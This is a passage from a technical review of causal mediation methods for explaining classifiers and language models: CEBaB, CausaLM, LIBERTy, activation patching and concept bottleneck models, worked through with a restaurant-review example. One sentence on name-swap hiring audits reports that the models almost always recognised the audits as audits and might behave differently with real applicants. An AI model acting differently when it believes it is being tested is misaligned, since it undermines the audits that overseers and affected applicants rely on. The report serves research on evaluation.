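- indirect: E[Y(c′) − Y(c′, M(c)) | C = c]
- spurious: E[Y(c′) | C = c′] − E[Y(c′) | C = c].

The spurious part comes from common causes. In the story about attentive owners, the gap between well-served and badly served diners is 1.75 stars, of which 1.0 is direct, none is indirect and 0.75 is spurious. The direct part is smaller than the 1.15 stars calculated for all diners because it is an average over the badly served diners, only half of whom like the food.

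Plečko (2026) applied the decomposition to ten open-weight language models in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Each model received a person's race, sex and age from an American survey and wrote a short story that mentioned, for example, the person's education, income and marijuana use. A second model extracted these details. The direct effect of being Black or Hispanic rather than white on monthly marijuana use was −3.8 percentage points in the survey and +4.3 points in the stories by Gemma 3 27B.

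The diabetes results show why the division is useful. In the survey, the direct effect was +5.7 points and the indirect effect +2.7, but a spurious effect of −5.2 largely hid them because the minority respondents were younger. When Qwen 3.5 27B generated all the details, including race and age, the direct effect became −1.8 and the indirect effect −6.3. Across the ten models, 7% to 44% of the effects that disadvantage the protected group in reality changed sign. These model results describe invented populations, and the same models might judge a real applicant differently. Plečko also treats all mediators as one group, which avoids any recanting witness but means that the indirect effect cannot show whether income or exercise is responsible.

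Okanović and colleagues let the user choose individual paths. In their example, an analyst wants invented applicant profiles in which sex affects salary only through education. Their program changes a statistical model of the population accordingly, draws a profile from it and prompts a language model to write a story containing those facts. When they removed all effects, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered four language models. When they allowed the paths through education, a larger gap remained, as intended. Similar results across the four language models are expected, because the program had already set every relevant fact. The experiment shows that the models can write up a corrected profile, but it doesn't test what they would do with a CV.

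Audits that change only the name provide evidence about the name path. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect of the name after correction for multiple tests. The method did detect disparities that they had planted, so it was not simply too weak. However, the models almost always identified transparent audits as audits, and might behave differently with real applicants. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was also as large as any demographic effect they measured. Such an audit holds education and experience fixed, so even a perfect one would leave three of the four paths in the hiring example unexamined.

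Mediators are harder to set in images. Plečko points out that a picture may not be able to convey a person's level of education. A classifier that sees only a photograph can still respond to education through its visible consequences, such as clothing, but a researcher then has to know how education affects clothing. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies gender bias in models that process both images and text, and finds that their output is most sensitive to changes in the layers that process language. But its mediators are parts of the network, so the results do not show whether gender influences the output through clothing, setting or any other concept in the picture.

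## Which effect do edited, generated and matched inputs measure?

Which effect a comparison of two inputs measures depends on what happens to the other concepts, as with audits that change only the name on a CV. Researchers sometimes define one effect but obtain inputs that measure another, so the formula in a paper is an unreliable guide to the effect actually measured.

For example, one reviewer had poor service and thought the food was poor, and the classifier predicts 1.5 stars from her review. If the service had been good but her opinion of the food had stayed the same, the classifier would have predicted 2.0 stars, so the direct effect of service is 0.5 stars. The total effect also depends on whether she would have liked the food after good service, which we can't learn from the review.

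### Edits by people

The simplest way to get a changed input is to ask someone to rewrite the text. For the CEBaB benchmark of 2022, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change one aspect of each: food, service, ambiance or noise. The workers made the aspect positive or negative, or removed any sign of it. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text in the resulting collection of 15,089 and rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor was supposed to make.

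CEBaB's formula, the individual causal concept effect, defines a total effect, because it fixes only the background conditions and the concept under study and lets the other concepts change as a result. But the benchmark's reference values are direct effects, because its editors were told to keep everything else in the text constant. An editor who made the waiter friendly in our review would leave the complaint about the food in place, and the prediction would rise by 0.5 stars.

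Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. When an aspect changed from negative to positive, the predictions and the human ratings rose by these amounts on average:

| Aspect | BERT's prediction | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 stars | 1.84 stars |
| Service | 1.42 stars | 0.98 stars |
| Ambiance | 1.27 stars | 0.93 stars |
| Noise | 0.75 stars | 0.72 stars |

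They consider the two columns well aligned, although service affected BERT's ratings 45% more than the human raters'. The figure of 1.42 stars for service excludes anything that good service adds by making the food seem better. It is averaged over whatever the edited reviews said about the other aspects, so it is a standardized direct effect. CEBaB treats an edit from poor to good service and one from good to poor as the same effect with opposite signs. In the review example, these edits changed the rating by 1.0 and 1.3 stars, so equal numbers of both would give an average of 1.15.

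The formula and the edits agree if "service" means what the text expresses about the service. Changing a sentence about the waiter does not alter the sentence about the soup, so the direct and total effects are the same. This reading also explains the third label, "unknown", because a review can leave out the service even though the service at the dinner had some quality. But Abraham and colleagues describe the edits as reviews that people would have written if an aspect of the dining experience had been different and all else the same. Real service can change how the food seems, and holding all else the same excludes that influence.

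Some edits also changed more than they should have. The distribution of the share of characters changed had peaks at about 28% and 77%, so many workers rewrote most of the text. In one pair of edits, the ambiance label changes only from negative to unknown, but the text changes from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The raters gave the first text one star and the second five. The comparison therefore attributes the reversal of the diner's whole opinion to ambiance.

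### Matching and regression

A researcher without edited texts can look for existing texts that differ in the concept being studied. Matching on all the other concepts means comparing our review with reviews that describe good service and equally poor food. These average 2.0 stars, so the difference is again the direct effect of 0.5. Because other people wrote these reviews, a comparison with only one of them also includes differences in writing style. Rare combinations of concepts may have no matching reviews.

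Matching on service alone gives a very different answer. The average prediction for all reviews with good service is 4.0 stars, 2.5 more than the prediction for our review. This estimates the total effect, but it assumes that a diner who disliked the food after poor service is as likely as anyone else to enjoy it after good service. It also includes any confounding. In the story about attentive owners, the same calculation would count the effect of a better cook as an effect of service.

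A cruder method, which Abraham and colleagues call CONEXP, uses the difference in average prediction, which Goyal and colleagues had also calculated for their coloured bars. It gives the same estimate, 1.75 stars, for every review.

Regression can estimate either the direct or the total effect, depending on which concept labels it includes. The researcher fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the labels, then changes the label for service. If food is also among the labels, the researcher holds it fixed and the result is a direct effect. With a term for the interaction between food and service, the regression gives 0.5 stars for our review. Without that term, a linear regression gives the same effect for every review, which is 1.18 stars if half of all diners receive good service. This is more than twice the correct direct effect for our review. Leaving food out of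 the regression gives the average total effect of 1.75 stars.

On CEBaB, matching on all the aspects did best overall, although it was meant only as a baseline for more elaborate methods. Abraham and colleagues attribute the good results of matching and regression to their use of predicted labels for every aspect and the direction of the change. Another reason may be that both target the direct effect, as the edits do. CONEXP also uses the direction of the change, but it targets the total effect when there is no confounding. In the review example, a benchmark like CEBaB would use an average of 1.15 stars as the correct answer and count CONEXP's 1.75 as an error, although 1.75 is exactly the total effect.

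### Erasing a concept

Rewriting text automatically without disturbing its other properties was still very difficult in 2020. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) therefore changed the classifier's internal representation of the text. It gave a copy of BERT additional training so that the representation would no longer reveal the concept under study but would still contain certain other concepts, called control concepts. The estimated effect is the difference between the predictions made with the original and altered representations.

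Erasing one concept while protecting a control concept can measure a direct or a total effect, depending on how the two concepts are related. Feder and colleagues use the example of a program that classifies political articles as positive or negative, where the politician under discussion influences the writer's choice of adjectives. If the researcher erases the adjectives and protects the politician, the control concept is a common cause, and the result is the total effect of the adjectives, provided they influence no other concept. If the researcher instead erases the politician and protects the adjectives, the control concept is a mediator, and the result is a direct effect because it excludes the politician's influence through the adjectives. The paper's definition uses the term "potentially confounding" for the control concept in both cases. It assumes that one can change a concept and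 leave all others untouched, as Goyal and colleagues had assumed for images.

Leaving the mediator unprotected does not turn the result into a total effect. If service and food are correlated, training a network to discard information about service may also remove some information about food. This loss depends on the correlation, so it would occur even if service did not affect food and attentive owners improved both. Feder and colleagues report that a competing method without control concepts tends to overestimate effects for this reason.

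Erasure also measures a different effect from the other methods, because it compares poor service with no information about service. Suppose half of all diners are served well, and a classifier trained on the altered representation predicts, for each review, the average rating of all reviews with the same opinion of the food. Two in seven of the diners who disliked the food had good service, so the prediction for our review rises from 1.5 to 1.64 stars. Across all reviews, the increases for badly served diners and the decreases for well-served ones cancel exactly. CausaLM's average measure compares the mean predictions before and after erasure, so it would be zero even for a classifier that depends heavily on service.

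Abraham and colleagues note that CausaLM is suited only to changes that make an aspect unknown. In their BERT results, removing a negative account of the service raised the predicted rating by 0.89 stars, while replacing it with a positive one raised it by 1.42.

### Inputs generated from a causal model

The LIBERTy benchmark of January 2026 is designed to measure total effects. Toker and colleagues wrote equations for the concepts in three kinds of text. A classifier has to predict from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work, diagnose a disease from a medical forum post, or judge a job applicant from a personal statement. A program draws the concept values from the equations, and the 2024 language model GPT-4o turns them into text. GPT-4o also receives an outline and invented details about the author, which act as background terms.

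After a change to one concept and its consequences, GPT-4o writes the text again from the same outline and details. It always picks the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't contribute to the difference between the two texts.

In the model of nurses, the equation for the department is

D = round(0.5 G + 0.4 R + 0.4 + ε),

restricted to values from 0 to 3. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a code for race, and ε is the background term. A value of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. For a Black male nurse, whose R is 0, with ε = 1.0, the sum is 1.9 and he works in psychiatry. Making him a woman lowers the sum to 1.4, which rounds to intensive care. One of the published examples shows exactly this change: the interview with a male psychiatric nurse becomes an interview with a female nurse in intensive care. The classifier's response to the new department counts as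 part of the effect of gender. With ε = 1.2, the sums would be 2.1 and 1.6, and the nurse would stay in psychiatry.

Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods on five classifiers, using two scores. The error distance, which is zero for a perfect method, averages three measures of how far the estimated effect is from the reference effect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two possible changes to the same text has the larger effect on a class. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

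Counterfactuals that the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote by editing the originals had an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. The best method, a form of matching, had an error of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. It chooses the most similar existing texts according to a network fine-tuned to predict the label. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat and colleagues (2023) had found the reverse on CEBaB, where generated counterfactuals did better than matching.

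### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues believe that a method can score well on CEBaB by imitating human edits. CEBaB's reference texts are human edits, and language models edit short, simple reviews much as people do. LIBERTy's reference texts follow equations that Gemini was not given, so Gemini's edits reflect its assumptions about how the concepts are related. Matching uses texts generated from those equations, so the matched texts reflect how the concepts occur together.

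The change of estimand suggests another explanation. An edit that changes a nurse's gender and leaves her in psychiatry is right for a direct effect, which is what CEBaB asks for, and wrong for a total effect, which is what LIBERTy asks for. Toker and colleagues did not test this possibility separately, but they did compare four prompts that differ in what Gemini may change. They ran this comparison on the job applications, with the three classifiers that they had fine-tuned. The table adds two forms of matching, averaged over the same three classifiers:

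| Method | What may change besides the concept | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt "Only Change" | Nothing | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Prompt "Mediators and Confounders" | Mediators, but not confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Prompt "Fix Confounders" | Anything except confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Prompt "Fix All" | Concepts linked to the one changed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Matching on all other concepts | Nothing, or one concept if there is no exact match | 0.40 | 0.71 |
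| Matching with the fine-tuned network | Whatever the network treats as unimportant | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The paper describes "Mediators and Confounders" as the best prompt and uses it in all the other experiments, but "Fix All" did better on both reported scores. The name "Fix All" is also misleading. The paper describes the prompt as holding every other concept fixed, but the printed wording tells Gemini that causally linked concepts may need to be adjusted. Only the prompt "Only Change" asks for everything else to stay the same, and it did worst. We would expect this if the change of estimand mattered, because a prompt that asks for a direct effect should do badly on a benchmark of total effects.

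However, the change of estimand can explain only part of the reversal. The prompts differ by at most 0.05 in error, while the best prompt is 0.14 worse than matching on all other concepts. That form of matching is also meant to estimate a direct effect, so the same mismatch should have affected it. It may hold the other concepts fixed only loosely, because the eight concepts have 3,456 possible combinations and only 500 texts were available to choose from.

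Two other differences probably contributed. GPT-4o wrote the classifiers' training texts and the texts available for matching, but Gemini wrote the edits, and their unfamiliar style may affect a classifier's predictions. The prompts given to Gemini also did not specify how the mediators should change. For example, they do not mention that men tend to have more education than women in LIBERTy's invented labour market. A newer language model might edit more skilfully but would still lack this information.

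Separating the results by concept would test whether the change of estimand caused the reversal. In the model of job applications, volunteering and certificates influence only the applicant's quality label, which the classifier has to predict from the text, so their direct and total effects on the classifier are the same. If the change of estimand did cause the reversal, generated counterfactuals should do about as well as matching for these two concepts and worse for gender, race and age, which influence education. The published scores are averages over all concepts, so they cannot show whether this happens.

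The fine-tuned network's success also calls for caution, because it is unclear which effect this form of matching measures. The network was trained to predict the label, so it treats texts as similar when they are alike in ways that matter for the label. In the extreme case, it would match texts on the rating alone. A badly served diner who liked the food (3.0 stars) would then be paired with a well-served diner who disliked it (2.0) instead of one who liked it (4.5), and good service would seem to lower the rating by one star. Real networks retain much more than the rating, and the good scores suggest that the problem is not severe in LIBERTy.

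The size of the advantage also depends on the classifier. The matching network is a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. When the classifier was another DeBERTa trained on the same task, the network's error was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the next best method, which matches on the predicted probabilities of all the concepts. When the classifier was GPT-4o, the two errors were 0.48 and 0.52. When GPT-4o judged job applications, generated counterfactuals had the smallest error, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the matching network.

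### What low sensitivity to gender can mean

LIBERTy's reference effects also show how strongly each classifier responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues calculate this sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in class probabilities and averaging them over many texts. For gender in job applications, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.208, while the effect of gender on the true quality label was 0.369. They suspect that GPT-4o's lower sensitivity reflects training intended to reduce bias.

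But these are total effects, so a low figure does not show that the model ignores gender. In the equations for job applications, gender affects quality only through education and its consequences. GPT-4o's sensitivity to education was 0.679, half the true effect of 1.357. A model that did not use gender directly but gave education half its proper weight would have about half the true sensitivity to gender, close to the observed 56%. A model that scored women higher for their gender but lower for their lower education could also have a low total effect, because the two effects would partly cancel.

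The interviews with nurses give more support to the explanation that Toker and colleagues prefer. GPT-4o responded to the nurse's department almost as strongly as it should have (1.203, against a true effect of 1.232), but its response to gender was less than half the true effect (0.594, against 1.271). But gender also acts through the type of nursing licence, to which GPT-4o responded only half as strongly as it should have. Changing the gender in the text while holding the education, experience, department and licence fixed would settle the question. This would measure a direct effect, for which the simplest kind of edit is the right method, even though it did worst at estimating LIBERTy's total effects.

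### Images that show each effect

Image generators can produce a separate picture for each effect. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) introduced a way to estimate direct, indirect and total effects on images. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) does this with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Running the process backwards turns a photograph into the noise that would have produced it, and this noise serves as the background term. A second network adds a short code for high-level traits, such as the shape of a face, and this code helps keep the person recognisable.

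The generator then combines the same background terms with the new concept and the old mediators (direct effect), the old concept and the new mediators (indirect effect), or the new values of both (total effect).

Rasal and colleagues subtract from each result the image that the generator produces when nothing changes, so that reconstruction errors don't count as effects. They use the differences to inspect the generator. To explain a classifier, a researcher could give it all four images and compare the predictions.

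They check their calculations by confirming that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. But they use Pearl's definitions, under which the sum can fall short when the concept and the mediator interact, as they do in one of the datasets, where handwritten digits with thicker strokes are also brighter. A pixel just outside a thin stroke has a brightness of 0. If the stroke becomes thicker but keeps its old brightness of 100, the pixel changes by 100, which is the direct effect. If the stroke becomes brighter but stays thin, the pixel doesn't change, so the indirect effect is 0. If the stroke becomes thicker and its brightness rises to 150, the pixel changes by 150, which is 50 more than the direct and indirect effects combined. Even if the effects on the images did add up, the effects on a classifier's predictions might not.

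Generated images also need checking for unwanted changes. In early tests on photographs of celebrities, making people smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the generator four more attributes, including baldness and hats, and holding them fixed. Their model also has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth. To simulate a smile, they set both to "yes", which gives the total effect only if everyone who smiles opens their mouth. For someone who would smile with closed lips, setting both adds a change that the smile would not have caused.

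In a test on digits, making the generator follow the new concept values more strictly raised the share of images that a separate classifier recognised as the requested digit from 97.5% to 99.9%. However, it also more than tripled the error when the generator had to reproduce an image unchanged. Such errors can be mistaken for effects of the concept when the images are used to explain a classifier.

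A more basic problem would remain even with a perfect generator. Rasal and colleagues point out that even unlimited data would not determine their model's code for high-level traits, because different codes can fit the same images equally well. Those codes can lead to different counterfactuals.

### The total effect for a single review

The review by the diner who had poor service and disliked the food has the same difficulty, and here we can calculate how much it matters. Let q be the share of diners like her, who dislike the food after poor service, who would have liked it after good service. Assume also that they would then have written reviews typical of people with that experience. The average prediction for them would have been 4.5 stars if they liked the food and 2.0 if they did not, so the average total effect is

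4.5 q + 2.0 (1 − q) − 1.5 = 0.5 + 2.5 q.

The 0.5 is the direct effect, and the rest comes from the better opinion of the food.

The data limit q but do not determine it. After poor service, half of all diners like the food and half do not. Let p be the share of the first half who would also have liked it after good service. Since 80% of all diners like the food after good service,

0.5 p + 0.5 q = 0.8, and therefore q = 1.6 − p.

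Neither share can exceed 1, and when either is 1, the other is 0.6. So q lies between 0.6 and 1, and the total effect lies between 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 2.0 stars and 0.5 + 2.5 × 1 = 3.0 stars. These effects are averages over diners in her position. For the diner herself, the expected change is 0.5 stars if she would still have disliked the food and 3.0 stars if she would have liked it.

Only an assumption about diners can narrow the range. More reviews would not, nor would an experiment that assigned service at random. If good service never makes anyone like the food less, p is 1 and the total effect is 2.0 stars. If opinions after good and poor service are unrelated, q is 0.8 and the total effect is 2.5 stars, the same as from matching on service alone.

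A program that generates reviews from a structural causal model always returns a definite answer because its equations already contain such an assumption. Suppose each diner has a background term U, a random number between 0 and 1, and likes the food after poor service if U is below 0.5. For good service, the programmer could write the rule that a diner likes the food if U is below 0.8, or instead that a diner likes it if U is above 0.2. Either way, 50% of diners like the food after poor service and 80% after good service, so the two programs produce reviews with identical statistics. For diners who had poor service and disliked the food, the average total effect is 2.0 stars in the first program and 3.0 in the second. Rewriting only the passage about the waiter adds 0.5 stars in both.

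## When one concept affects another inside the model

When a researcher rewrites only the passage about the waiter, the classifier's internal estimate of the food may still change. The classifier may have learned from its training reviews that bad service and bad food go together. It may then give less weight to "the soup was good" when the diner also complains about a rude waiter.

Service can therefore affect the classifier through food in two ways. Poor service changes the diner's opinion of the food, and so what the diner writes about it. The text about the service also changes the network's internal representation of the food. Holding the food passage fixed blocks only the first route.

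### A direct effect that contains mediation

Suppose a network calculates two numbers from a review, a service estimate s and a food estimate m, and then predicts

rating = 1.5 + 0.5 s + 2.5 m.

The service estimate is 1 if the diner praises the waiter and 0 if she complains. The food estimate depends on both passages:

| | Complaint about the food | Praise for the food |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the waiter | m = 0, rating 1.5 | m = 0.6, rating 3.0 |
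| Praise for the waiter | m = 0, rating 2.0 | m = 1.0, rating 4.5 |

In the review example, making the waiter polite adds 1.5 stars if the diner liked the food. The better service estimate accounts for 0.5 of these, and the rise in the food estimate from 0.6 to 1.0 accounts for the other 1.0. Half of the badly served diners liked the food, so 0.5 stars of their average direct effect of 1.0 star are mediated by the food estimate inside the network. Of the total effect of 1.75 stars, 0.5 come from the service estimate alone, 0.5 pass through food only inside the network, and 0.75 come from the diners' better opinions of the food.

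Another network could produce the same ratings without any internal mediation. Its food estimate would be 1 for praise and 0 for a complaint, whatever the diner wrote about the waiter, and its formula would be 1.5 + 0.5 s + 1.5 m + 1.0 s m. Because the ratings always match, editing reviews cannot distinguish the two networks. The difference matters if a restaurant also uses the food estimate to judge its cooks, because the first network would lower that estimate when the waiter was rude.

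People who grade essays have a similar tendency, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for it in 12 language models that scored essays. After a statistical correction for real differences between essays, the remaining correlation between a judge's scores averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. This figure depends heavily on the correction. For the same human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another. Even a reliable correlation would not show that a model's estimate of one trait changes its estimate of another, since a general impression of the essay could raise both, so testing for that effect requires an intervention inside the network.

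### Copying internal states from one run to another

The usual intervention is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the model's activations (the numbers it calculates) at one layer and word position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", those activations were enough to cause the change.

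The same procedure distinguishes the two review networks. The first run uses a review with a rude waiter and good food (3.0 stars), and the second uses the same review with a polite waiter (4.5 stars). In the network with internal mediation, copying the food estimate from the second run into the first raises the rating to 4.0, so the indirect effect is 1.0 star. Copying the food estimate from the first run into the second lowers the rating to 3.5, which is still 0.5 stars above the first run's rating, so the direct effect is 0.5 stars. In the other network, the food estimate is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the entire 1.5-star effect is direct.

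These are natural effects, but they don't require cross-world independence, because a program can process both texts and then run in the mixed state.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this advantage to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the direct effect, they made this change but held part of the network at the values it had with "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave that part of the network the values it would have had with "man".

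They also studied attention heads, which control how much information the model takes from other words when it processes each word. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 heads in a small GPT-2 had the same effect as changing all of them. The combined effect of all the heads differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset.

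Vig and colleagues measure both the direct and indirect effects starting from the unedited sentence, so the sum of the two leaves out the mediated interaction. The sum still came close to the total effect, which they found surprising for a nonlinear model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses the example of a review changed from positive to negative. It instead defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which makes the interaction part of the indirect effect.

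Interactions can also make a weak indirect effect misleading. Suppose the review network stores its food estimate in two places and uses the lower value. Copying either value alone from the polite-waiter run leaves the rating at 3.0 stars, but copying both raises it to 4.0. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reasons in this way, taking a weak indirect effect to imply a strong direct effect and therefore a mediator with no strong causal role. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) is about such hidden interactions in activation patching.

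### From neurons to concepts

More recent studies patch states that stand for concepts people can name, rather than individual neurons or attention heads. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examines two-step questions, such as where the company that makes a product has its headquarters, with the company as the mediator. Patching showed clear signs of this intermediate answer for some questions, while the model seemed to answer others directly, so an indirect effect averaged over all the questions could describe neither group well. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) copies a subspace (a set of directions in the activations that together encode concepts) from one context to another and measures how the model's predictions change.

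Before researchers call a state "food quality", they need evidence that it changes with the food described in the text and that the network uses it. Vig and colleagues point out that a program trained to read a property from the activations may succeed even if the network doesn't use that information. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divides the causal influence of an internal structure into the three factors in its title and tests them with 50 concepts in four language models. Roughly, changing the structure must be able to move the output, the concept must respond to such movement, and the movement must be in the concept's direction.

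The state should also represent the concept in the same way across different kinds of text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares each attention head's indirect effect with how consistently the head encodes a concept across formats. As the title indicates, a head can have a large indirect effect without encoding the concept consistently. A state that passes a patching test on short reviews may therefore not represent food quality in long ones.

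Finally, the state should not encode a second concept along with the first. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if an intervention on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. With a suitable measure of angles, the directions for such concepts are nearly at right angles. Service and food in the review example are not causally separable, so their directions may overlap, and a researcher who changes one may also change the other. Even if the directions were at right angles, internal mediation would still be possible, because a later layer could calculate the food estimate partly from the service estimate.

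Even when a state meets all these conditions, it can be hard to tell which concept it represents. The number m in the first network rises when the waiter becomes polite, so it might represent the diner's general satisfaction with the meal instead of the food. The 1.0-star effect would then pass through satisfaction, and "service affects the rating through food" would be the wrong explanation. A researcher could test this by adding complaints about noise, which should lower m if it represents general satisfaction. If the same network also answers questions about the food alone, the researcher could copy m from one run to another and see whether those answers change.

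### Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model makes this search unnecessary by building the concepts into the network. One part predicts the concepts from the input, and another predicts the label from the concepts. A user who notices a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and see how the label changes.

In the plain form of these models, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. Suppose the first review network misclassifies a joke about the waiter as a complaint, in a review that praises the food. Correcting the service estimate from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 stars, but the food estimate stays at 0.6, even though the same mistake made it too low. The 0.5 stars is therefore a direct effect, with the food estimate held at 0.6.

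If the model has a graph with an arrow from service to food, it recalculates the food estimate as 1.0 after the correction, and the rating rises by 1.5 stars. This increase is a total effect inside the model. If the user also sets the food estimate by hand, this blocks the arrow and gives a controlled direct effect, which is again 0.5 stars.

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) let the network learn such a graph during training. They tested it on photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the uncorrected labels by about 15 percentage points. Plain bottleneck models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain. Before any corrections, the model with the graph was only slightly less accurate than the others, at 78.2% compared with 79.0% for a plain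 bottleneck model and 79.6% for an ordinary network.

A correction that spreads through the graph gives the total effect in the model, which may differ from the total effect in the world. Dominici and colleagues stress that their graph describes how the model makes inferences. In one of their examples, adding lipstick to a person's description also changes "no heavy makeup" to "heavy makeup". This is a reasonable guess about a stranger who wears lipstick, but putting on lipstick does not cause anyone to wear heavy makeup.

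In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) use a graph that is meant to match real causes. They object that a plain model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" could suggest that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer. An algorithm proposes arrows from the data, and a language model with access to background documents settles the doubtful ones. Each concept is then a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that depend on the input. The arrows are often wrong in larger problems. The procedure made 18 mistakes on a simulated insurance dataset with 52 true arrows, and 10 on a medical one with 46. Each mistake can send a correction to the wrong concepts or stop it from reaching the right ones.

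Both groups also tested whether a user can block an effect. De Felice and colleagues invented a manager who considers actors qualified only if they are attractive, and hires qualified actors with pointy noses. Attractiveness should therefore have no effect on hiring once "qualified" is fixed. Fixing it reduced the causal concept effect of attractiveness to 0.0% in their model, but raised it from 12.3% to 21.9% in a plain bottleneck model with a linear final step. Dominici and colleagues found that blocking removed the whole effect in their model but left 98% of it in a plain one.

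The zeros follow from the design, because no other arrow connects the two concepts. They show that the user can remove an unwanted path, but they apply only to interventions on the concepts inside the model. Editing the photograph to make the actor more attractive might also change the model's estimate of the nose, and through it the hiring decision.

If the model represents a concept by a probability or a list of numbers instead of a plain yes or no, that representation can also contain information about other properties, a problem called leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Ambiance could then affect the rating through the food concept and be mistaken for an effect of food, even though the model has no direct path from the text to the rating.

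### Training concepts to carry their own effects

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation analysis to train a network as well as to examine it. Its system, CCW-Net, keeps an existing network unchanged and adds layers that turn that network's last internal state into one vector (a list of numbers) per concept. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can express details, such as how the aircraft is climbing. A final layer calculates the output from these vectors.

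They divide the total effect (TE) into a direct effect (DE), an interventional indirect effect for each concept j, and a remainder for interactions among the concepts:

TE = DE + Σ_j IE_j + IE_μ.

The direct effect is zero by construction, because the input can affect the output only through the concept vectors. Interventional effects don't require a causal order among the concepts, so they suit a network that computes all the vectors in parallel.

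Three additional training penalties are meant to make each concept responsible for its own effect. Let h(0) be the output when all the concept vectors are zero, and Δ_j the change when only concept j takes its actual vector. The penalties push the network towards these conditions:

- **Necessity:** if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one typical of its presence should not change the output.
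- **Sufficiency:** h(0) plus the Δ_j of all the concepts that are present should equal the correct output.
- **Independence:** the Δ_j of all the concepts should add up to the difference between the actual output and h(0).

An auxiliary penalty stops a few of the present concepts from carrying the whole effect.

The necessity condition makes sense when concepts exclude one another. For example, a stray "left turn" vector should not steer a car that should be driving straight. The condition, however, suits reviews poorly. If a diner complains about both the waiter and the food, adding good service should raise the rating from 1.5 to 2.0 stars, but the penalty would discourage this direct effect.

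Rountree and colleagues measured what share of the effect passed through concepts that were present:

| Task | CCW-Net with the penalties | CCW-Net without them | Earlier type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird species | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The earlier models predicted the concepts almost as accurately, so accurate concept predictions do not guarantee that the output depends on the right concepts. Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. In driving, the penalties made a difference that is within the margin of error, and the bird models did not use them. The bird test also favours CCW-Net, because it sets each concept's vector to zero in turn, and the vectors of absent concepts are already close to zero.

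A test that added a placebo concept to the aircraft task gives stronger evidence for the penalties. Without them, 98.2% of the measured effect passed through the placebo. With them, the share fell to 28.2%, which is still a lot for a concept that should have no effect. Closing the direct path therefore doesn't ensure that effects are attributed to the right concepts.

### Does additive training hide interactions?

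The independence and sufficiency penalties both discourage interactions. In the review example, a bad evening gets 1.5 stars. Adding the separate contributions of good service and good food raises the rating to 3.5, but a review with both should get 4.5. A network can avoid the penalties in two ways.

One option is to drop the interaction, as the linear regression did when it added 1.18 stars for good service in every review. If half of all diners are served well, this additive formula accounts for 97% of the variation among the four average ratings, so a test of overall accuracy would hardly reveal the change. The explanation would be correct for the new network but wrong for the classifier it replaced.

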